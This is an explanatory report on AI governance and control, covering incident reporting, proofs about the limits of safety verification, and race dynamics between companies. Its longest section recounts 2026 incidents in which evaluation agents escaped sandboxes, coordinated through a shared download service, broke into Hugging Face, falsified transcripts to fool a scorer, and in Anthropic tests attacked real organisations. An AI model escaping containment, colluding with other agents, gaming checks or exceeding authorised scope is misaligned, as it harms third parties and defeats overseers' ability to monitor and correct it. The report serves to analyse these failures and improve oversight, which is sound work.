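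This account comes from one former insider, who had long argued that the risks were serious. He credits the change to what the models could do, not to anyone's warnings. Officials acted because they feared cyberattacks, so we can infer little about whether they now believed AI could cause human extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted in May that a government which failed to invest in resilience would be driven to harsher and less effective measures, and the episode fits that prediction. By September, Trump was encouraging the industry to police itself.

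### Threats that nobody listed

An official list contains the dangers its writers feared at the time. Incident reports can reveal others. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can file reports too. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary, which could reveal a pattern that no single company would notice.

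SB 53 defines a critical safety incident by the dangers its drafters already had in mind, so companies have no duty to report a new kind of harm. A broader system would include surprises and near misses. The EU Code defines near misses as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Representative Deborah Ross has proposed a bill to help people report flaws in AI voluntarily. Companies also have to keep good records before anything goes wrong, since the Code warns that relevant information may otherwise be scattered or overwritten.

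Even a good reporting system detects a threat only after an incident, and it may never detect a gradual harm. If a thousand employers each hire one fewer writer, there is no incident to report.

General resilience helps even when nobody has predicted the cause of the harm. A hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack by a criminal or a runaway agent, and from a faulty software update. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of a country's AI strategy. Resilience is difficult to build because many people have to work on it at once. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to share warnings, and thousands of schools, hospitals and local governments have to act on them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is not known for doing this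 well.

Resilience also depends on people surviving and being free to make repairs. It does little against extinction, or against a group that has used AI to take over the institutions that would organise the recovery.

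## Is it possible in principle to guarantee that an AI stays within limits?

If an AI's mistake could be irreversible, a good chance of recovering from it is not enough, so people want a guarantee, before anyone switches the system on, that it will stay within its limits. Some computer scientists argue that such a guarantee is mathematically impossible. Most of the theorems they rely on are beyond dispute, but what they imply about the systems people actually build is much less clear.

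Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They assumed, for the sake of argument, that people could write perfect control rules in a programming language. They then asked whether anyone could guarantee that a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far cleverer than any human, would do no harm.

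### The halting problem

A program that counts to ten eventually stops, or halts, but one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is to write a checker that takes any program and its input and always correctly determines whether the program will halt. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might halt the next day.

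Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write a checker that correctly predicts, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the checker to its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would halt, and halt if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so either prediction would be wrong.

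Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that a perfect harm-checker is impossible too:

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that always says correctly whether running a given program will harm people.
2. Take any program, T, and seal it off from the outside world so that it can't hurt anyone while it runs.
3. Write a new program that runs T and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T halts and is harmless if T runs forever.
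5. Give the new program to the harm-checker, without running it. The answer reveals whether T halts.
6. This would work for every T, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Nobody can solve the halting problem, so nobody can write the harm-checker.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, is more general. It states that no checker can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to "never outputs a bomb recipe" because that is a property of behaviour. It doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as being under a thousand lines long, which anyone can check by counting.

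To apply their result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that predicting whether it will do harm is at least as hard as the halting problem. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program, given enough memory, and people can still predict what it will do when it is running a calculator.

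### Stopping the car

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader claim, that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop, and distinguishes four kinds of control by what the car does next:

- *Explicit control*: it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- *Implicit control*: it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
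- *Aligned control*: it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- *Delegated control*: it doesn't wait for an order at all, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

Explicit control leaves the passenger in charge but could get them killed, while delegated control may be safer but leaves the passenger with no say. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both safety and control. People sometimes give foolish or malicious orders, so a machine that obeys them is unsafe, and letting it overrule them takes control away from people.

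The trade-off Yampolskiy describes between safety and control is real, but he hasn't proved that it is unavoidable. Someone in a lift chooses the floor but cannot open the doors between floors, and most people would call the lift both safe and under the passenger's control. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows only if control means having every order carried out and safety means no risk at all. He does hold this strict view of safety, writing that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's survival is at stake.

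The lift is an easy case because its makers could list in advance the orders it should refuse. If a machine understood far more than its makers, they might have to let it decide which orders to refuse, and then it would be in charge. Yampolskiy concentrates on this worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would also work in easier cases. But we can infer little about easier cases from failure in the worst one. He accepts, for instance, that people can verify and fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

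### Proving things about one program

The harm-checker in the proof has to work for every possible program, but nobody needs to run them all. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), another version of the same paper, Yampolskiy himself notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's theorem allows a checker to give correct answers about some programs.

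One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports this reply. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all simple machines of a given size. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, even the case of machines with five internal states was unsettled, because nobody could prove that about forty of them would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. It confirmed that no five-state machine beats the record holder since 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps.

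Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, rather than build an AI model first and then try to prove it safe. Bridge engineers work in much the same way, so they don't need a method for judging every possible steel structure.

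However, nobody builds large language models like this. Developers train each one as a whole, and can prove very little about the result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) calls the verification of neural networks "an open problem" and describes a yearly contest between programs that prove things about these networks. The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the task was to prove that small changes to a picture's pixels could not make the network mislabel it. A language model with 400 billion parameters is about 2,900 times as large. One part of the contest did use transformers, the type of network behind language models, but its designers had cut them down to two or three layers to make them manageable.

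Besides size, another difficulty is stating the limit exactly. This is easy for a rule about pixels, but nobody has stated "does no harm" in a form that a proof could use. AI models have recently become much better at writing proofs, and a simple program can check each step. But as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns, a proof checker cannot detect that people have specified the wrong thing. For example, an agent proven never to delete a file without permission could still overwrite the file with blanks.

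Some individual cases may also be beyond proof. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed proof system will be unable to prove some truths about cases that contain more information than the system can capture, however much computing power the verifier has. A developer can try to avoid such cases by choosing simpler designs, but these may be less capable.

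### Refusing whatever cannot be checked

Turing's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but not one that sometimes gives no answer. Such a checker can approve only the programs it proves safe and block the rest, including many that would have done no harm.

Millions of computers already use a checker of this kind. The Linux operating system has a feature called eBPF that lets people run small programs inside its core, where a program that never finished could freeze the machine. Linux runs one of these programs only if a checker can prove that it will finish and will use only the memory it is allowed. Researchers have found bugs in the checker, so the guarantee depends on the checker being written correctly.

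Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition. They call a machine containable only if its controllers can stop it when it would do harm *and let it act otherwise*. A cautious checker fails the second condition even if it keeps everyone safe. They require both because a superintelligence in a sealed box would be of little use. But their title suggests that people could not keep such a machine from doing harm, while their theorem shows only that no general method could do so without sometimes stopping it unnecessarily.

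Melo and colleagues suggest applying the same caution to a model's outputs. A separate program, the judge, would examine each output before anyone received it, and the system would replace any rejected output with a harmless one. No rejected output could then get out, even if nobody understood the model.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that examines outputs one at a time can also miss a plan spread over several outputs, such as a phishing attack in which each step looks innocent. Melo and colleagues recognise that their guarantee may not hold when a model runs in a loop as an agent. They would force the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, but this would also cut short long jobs that people wanted done.

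A checker that required a full proof of safety would block every large language model today, so a company that adopted it would have no models to sell.

### Real machines are finite

Turing's proof is about programs with unlimited time and memory. If a company stops every program after an hour, a checker can assess the program that Alfonseca and colleagues use in their proof by running T in isolation for an hour and seeing whether it finishes. A computer with limited memory has a limited number of possible states, so in principle a checker could go through them all.

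In practice, there are far too many states to check. A single megabit of memory, much less than a phone photo takes up, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, while Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 as a manageable number. There are also too many possible prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that the number of texts to check grows exponentially with their length. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of only 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

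Testing in isolation also works badly for a program that responds to the world, because a checker can't observe how an agent will answer an email that nobody has written yet.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the fullest recent argument against the finite-machine reply. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a checker could in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though this might take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite, but its roughly 10^44 positions are too many to examine. He then applies a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no checker can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite systems of any size. He thinks this matters because an AI that rewrites itself could become any of them. He concludes that a safety certificate can last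 only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

A company could, however, limit what its system can become, for example by capping its memory or permitting only changes that leave a proven output filter in place. The guarantee about the filter could then still hold as the system's behaviour changed. Such measures do sacrifice generality, as Gumbau Mezquita says, but a system that is not allowed to rewrite its own filter could still be extremely useful.

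His argument also has a gap, because his theorem is about all programs, safe and unsafe, while his conclusion is about programs already known to be safe. In his example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification leaves it able to answer at most one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and predicting the result is trivial. For some other kinds of self-modification, prediction is impossible in general. He is therefore right that no method works for every self-modifying system, but it doesn't follow that only a system that never changes can keep its certificate.

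### Accepting a small risk

Aviation regulators in America and Europe ask manufacturers to show that any failure likely to destroy an aircraft is extremely improbable, but nobody proves that an aircraft cannot crash. The regulators take "extremely improbable" to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. The theorems of Turing and Rice don't rule out such a bound for a particular AI system, because they rule out only a method that gives an exact answer for every program.

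Chin and colleagues also include reliability in their definition of control, and they say that how much is enough depends on the context. One of their examples is equipment that has to work 95% of the time. Such equipment could be out of action for 18 days a year, which might be acceptable for an office printer but not for a nuclear reactor's cooling system.

Researchers have begun to calculate such bounds for language models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for one prompt at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so its possible replies form a tree whose branches have known probabilities. The tool follows the most probable branches first and applies a chosen test to each complete reply. If replies with a combined probability of 70% have passed and others totalling 10% have failed, the chance of an acceptable reply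 must be between 70% and 90%, whatever is on the unexplored branches.

The tool was tested on five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. A prompt counted as safe if the chance of an acceptable reply was at least 90%. Of 300 prompts designed to draw toxic language from the largest model, the tool certified 279 as risky and one as safe, and left 20 undecided. These were hostile prompts, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. Still, the result is mathematically sound and covers models far larger than those in the verification contest.

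The result is also very narrow. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, each prompt took about two minutes, and a reply counted as toxic only if one particular classifier scored it that way. A model could give an unacceptable reply one time in ten and the prompt would still count as safe. A chatbot that answered a billion requests a day and failed on one in a million would fail a thousand times a day.

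Testing alone cannot show that an AI system meets the aviation standard of less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 342,000 years. Aircraft manufacturers rely instead on parts whose failure rates they know and on backups that fail independently. If each of two independent systems has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. A second copy of the same AI model is a poor backup, because a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably make the other fail too. Engineers also have statistical methods for estimating rare failures, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting them to language models as an open challenge. Attackers also search for prompts that make a model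 fail, so an average failure rate may understate the danger.

Yampolskiy would reject even a tiny risk of extinction. Taken literally, this standard would also forbid governments from keeping nuclear weapons and laboratories from storing dangerous viruses. A more workable standard would require the probability of extinction to be extremely low, which nobody can currently show for a highly capable AI system.

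### As many responses as disturbances

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, offers an older reason to doubt that people could control a cleverer machine. In 1956, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety: a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances to counter. In its simplest form, the law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. Then:

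number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A controller with 10 responses to 100 disturbances cannot narrow the result to fewer than 10 outcomes. It would need 100 responses to guarantee a single outcome.

Human supervisors don't have to match a superintelligent system move for move, even though it could do far more things than they have responses for. The formula suggests otherwise, but the assumption behind it often fails. For example, disconnecting a server from the internet blocks many different attacks from that server with the same result.

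Chin and colleagues turn the law into something closer to design advice, using the example of a thermostat. A heater lacks variety if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if it is powerful but its thermostat measures the temperature only once a year. For AI, this means disconnecting a server is useful only if somebody notices the attack in time.

They also distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will actually do. A powerful heater may leave a room cold if somebody has set it never to run at full strength. An off switch can be just as ineffective if managers are afraid to use it because a hospital depends on the system.

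The balance can shift in either direction. Companies that replace staff with AI lose people who could have stepped in, and AI-generated fake evidence gives courts more to deal with. But an organisation can train more staff, monitor more often, or limit what an agent can reach so that fewer disturbances are possible.

Chin and colleagues also draw on a later theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant that a good controller needs a good model of what it controls. This requirement is hard to meet with current AI, because nobody has a good model of how a large language model will behave in every situation. Blunt responses such as disconnection partly avoid this problem, because they work without anyone predicting what the system would have done.

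### How far the proofs reach

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, distinguished two meanings of "impossible": ruled out by a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that." The theorems of Turing and Rice prove that no single method can correctly judge every program, which is impossibility in the mathematical sense. Guaranteeing that a large language model will never do harm in the open world is, so far, impossible only in the weaker sense. Nobody knows how to do it, but nobody has proved that it can't be done for a suitably designed system.

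It is much easier to prove things about the components around a model than about the model itself. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot design that connects a large model, which no existing verifier can handle, to a small module that a verifier can check. An engineer might similarly prove that a payment program never releases more than $100 without a person's approval, however clever the agent requesting the money is.

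So a law that required proof that a frontier model was harmless would in effect ban frontier models. A legislature that wants a ban should debate it as one. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't eventually lead to nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, and the record of today's phones is no evidence that it would be.

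A law could reasonably demand proof of narrower claims, such as the $100 limit. Such a proof covers only the design and assumes that the hardware works and that nobody has left another way to pay. Operators can get these things wrong, as they did with the test environment in the Hugging Face case.

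## How well did limits on AI systems hold in 2026?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, agents running on them got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented failure of limits on AI, because both companies, a team of outside investigators and a UN panel have published accounts of it. The break-in also led other developers to search their own records, where they found more failures.

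### The test and the break-in

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to capture a "flag", a secret piece of text that an automatic scorer checks. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. But the agents shared a service for downloading software packages.

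OpenAI had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could use the download service to leave notes for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks.

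About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, with no human directing the individual steps. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the download service, found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and got into the company's production systems.

Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the test's scorer worked. Early accounts, such as one by Fortune (2026), had explained that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. But within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task. They searched for clues because they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating, though it made no such check.

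The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, though only on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people, but people rely on the same transcripts to find out what agents have been doing.

### Warnings from May to July

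OpenAI's report describes more than two months of warning signs:

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the download service, and by 26 May had reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this, but the message board stayed in use |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the download service and scanned the research network | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
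| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it crashed | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, repaired known flaws and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet through another flaw | Did not recognise the escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not recognise the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated a new alert, linked its agents to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

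Despite the outcome, OpenAI had much of the technical control it needed. Monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and OpenAI could have ended the tests either time. By 27 June, staff knew that agents were using the download service as a message board and as a route into the network, but in July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant. The information had not reached people who understood it and could act on it, which Rosenbacke and colleagues would call a failure of institutional control.

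Some of the failure was technical, though. Repairs in early July closed the routes that staff knew about, but agents found others within two days of the tests resuming. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, a critical commentary by thezvi, quotes a report that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a system it did not monitor by default.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring the reasoning that its models write down as they work. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* quotes a claim in OpenAI's report that this monitoring would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

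Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found out partly by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The tendency to cheat was already known. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by thezvi, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%. OpenAI had also withdrawn an internal model that kept trying to break out of sandboxes. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants acted out a loss of control at an AI company. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises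 showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what models could do.

### Failures at other developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six break-ins affected three organisations.

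Here a human mistake opened the way. Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The instructions told the models that they had none, while the machines were in fact online. The models therefore treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise, though what they did next varied:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
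- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious piece of software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

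Anthropic regards these more as operational failures than as alignment failures. That is a fair account of how the models got online, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, because correcting the network setting would not have changed how it behaved once it had evidence that its target was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. Because the model wasn't isolated, the institute had to rely on it to stay within its task. The model instead took a series of unauthorised actions online.

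Meta also admitted that its AI systems had misbehaved, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI kept finding more cases of its own. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company had notified dozens of third parties by late September. Its agents had bypassed access controls, used exposed credentials and posted unwanted material on other people's sites. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) reports more than 18,000 messages on one German programming site, though the figure comes from an AI-generated summary.

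### What held

Hugging Face detected the intruder, contained it and replaced stolen credentials without help from OpenAI. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models. The public registry's own security system removed Mythos 5's malicious software after about an hour. Hugging Face and the registry had no control over the models, but their defences still worked against the AI agents.

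A commercial model's safeguards hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so it used an open-weight model instead. It later advised other companies to have an open-weight model ready in case a commercial model's safeguards lock them out in an emergency.

OpenAI's off switches worked once it used them, because all copies of the research models were on computers it controlled. On 20 July, it blocked the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down every job using that family of models, but it then found another copy running and stopped it on 29 July.

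The attack on Hugging Face had faded before then without anyone at OpenAI stopping it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues could identify. The agents had also found little to help them fool the scorer. A time limit on every run is a crude control, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

Anthropic stopped faster than OpenAI had. It began its review on 23 July, found the first suspicious transcripts and suspended all its hacking tests the same day. But the attacks it was looking for went back to April, so it had taken months to discover the problem.

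The pauses that followed are better evidence of institutional control, because they delayed the companies' work. OpenAI halted work on its advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). In September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The new safeguards failed to stop that agent, but the company responded much faster than it had in June.

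OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is probably the year's clearest success, because the company acted on the test results before customers could use the model. However, OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a failure, and it can reverse the decision.

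Restricting a model's release does not guarantee that only approved people will use it. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, but unauthorised people still gained access, according to Tom's Hardware. A company's capacity to decide on such limits can also weaken. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups may do the work just as well, but it may be harder to tell who is responsible for objecting.

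### Too weak, or correctable?

The UN-mandated Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. The brief defines loss of control more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control for several days in July, when it could have stopped the agents but did not know that it needed to.

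The panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. It says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its deeper worry is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains that a model that gives wrong answers out of ignorance improves as it becomes more capable, but a model with a bad goal may become better at achieving it.

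Some commentators go further. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several mitigating facts, including that the test was about hacking and that OpenAI had disabled some safeguards. It argues that these facts miss the point, because researchers had long warned about an AI pursuing its assigned task by means nobody wanted.

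The more hopeful reading is that these were ordinary engineering faults, which people found and corrected before anyone suffered serious harm. Recorded Future notes that human attackers already used most of the same techniques. Joshua Saxe, a security expert, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. He still called the incident an inflection point. OpenAI found that its models can be more than a hundred times less prone to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Even so, a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would leave seven, and a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials that the others used.

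The two sides disagree most usefully about whether more capable models will behave better or worse. Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism" because the newest of its three models was the only one that stopped without prompting when it recognised a real target. But it admits that three isolated incidents with different circumstances are not a controlled comparison. The panel's argument is stronger in theory, but the panel doesn't show how often training produces bad goals or give a probability of a severe loss of control.

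The small amount of damage is weaker evidence for the hopeful reading than it seems. A Hugging Face employee who helped to analyse the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents had administrator-level access to some of the company's systems, so the harm was limited partly by the goals they happened to pursue. "Found and corrected" also overstates what happened in June and early July, when OpenAI found and corrected only part of the problem before restarting the tests.

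### Failures that nobody has counted

The known cases are a minimum. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that it had discovered only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A developer that has reported no incidents may not have looked for them.

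These cases are also no basis for estimating how often AI systems fail in ordinary use. The developers had removed safeguards and told the models to hack, which makes failure more likely than when a customer uses a model to make a spreadsheet. But companies test their most capable models this way before release, so the tests may give an early view of what other people's agents will soon be able to do.

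Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), and it could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes and into whether a developer's planned fixes would work (The Decoder).

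By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn investigators against calling the agents "rogue", because a focus on the models' behaviour could help the company defend its managers' decisions. The published record leaves those decisions unclear. OpenAI's report gives 7 July as the date the hacking tests resumed, but it does not identify who approved this or what that person had heard about the message board.

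## Can limits be enforced across companies and countries?

OpenAI could end its own hacking tests whenever it chose. A government that wants to limit AI has a harder job because it has to act before a technology becomes too widespread to change, restrain companies that fear losing to their rivals, and deal with models and chips that cross borders.

### Too early, then too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British commission on motor cars thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what exhaust fumes did, planners had built cities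 around the car.

AI is already partly entrenched. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, with many of the commitments lasting years. A company that owes that much would find it hard to pay if a law slowed it down. But every new frontier model isn't yet entrenched before its release, when no hospital depends on it and the developer can still test it and hold it back.

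Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct later. Legislators can do this by giving a rule an expiry date, so that they have to review it when they know more. But a useful rule can then disappear through inaction. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. For AI, it may be better to let only details such as a compute threshold expire, and keep the basic duties.

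*Triggers fixed in advance* spare people from deciding during a crisis. American stock exchanges generally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to publish how long they take to build and to check a system, and to say beforehand what will happen if checking falls behind. The comparison with stock exchanges is imperfect because share prices are public, while a developer times its own checks. A developer can also change a trigger that it set itself, unless a contract or a law prevents this.

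Legislators can also give officials *powers they can use quickly*. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Officials can only use such a power once they know about the risk. In July 2026, no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI itself had not noticed. Acting quickly also makes mistakes more likely, so it makes sense for emergency orders to expire soon.

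### Why companies race

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them, with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

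A promise to slow down doesn't help, because either company gains by breaking it. Inspection can help if companies caught racing are penalized. If inspectors catch a racing company with probability *p*, and it then loses *F* points, racing is worth *pF* less on average. Without inspection, racing earns a company one point more than slowing down, whatever the other company does, so slowing down becomes the better choice once *pF* is greater than 1. A penalty of 2 points is enough if the chance of being caught is more than half, but no penalty is large enough if inspectors never catch anyone.

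The scores are invented, and a company that feared its own technology would have different ones. If it thought racing alone was worth only 2, it would slow down as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. Inspection without penalties might then be enough. Some insiders think the danger is that great. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

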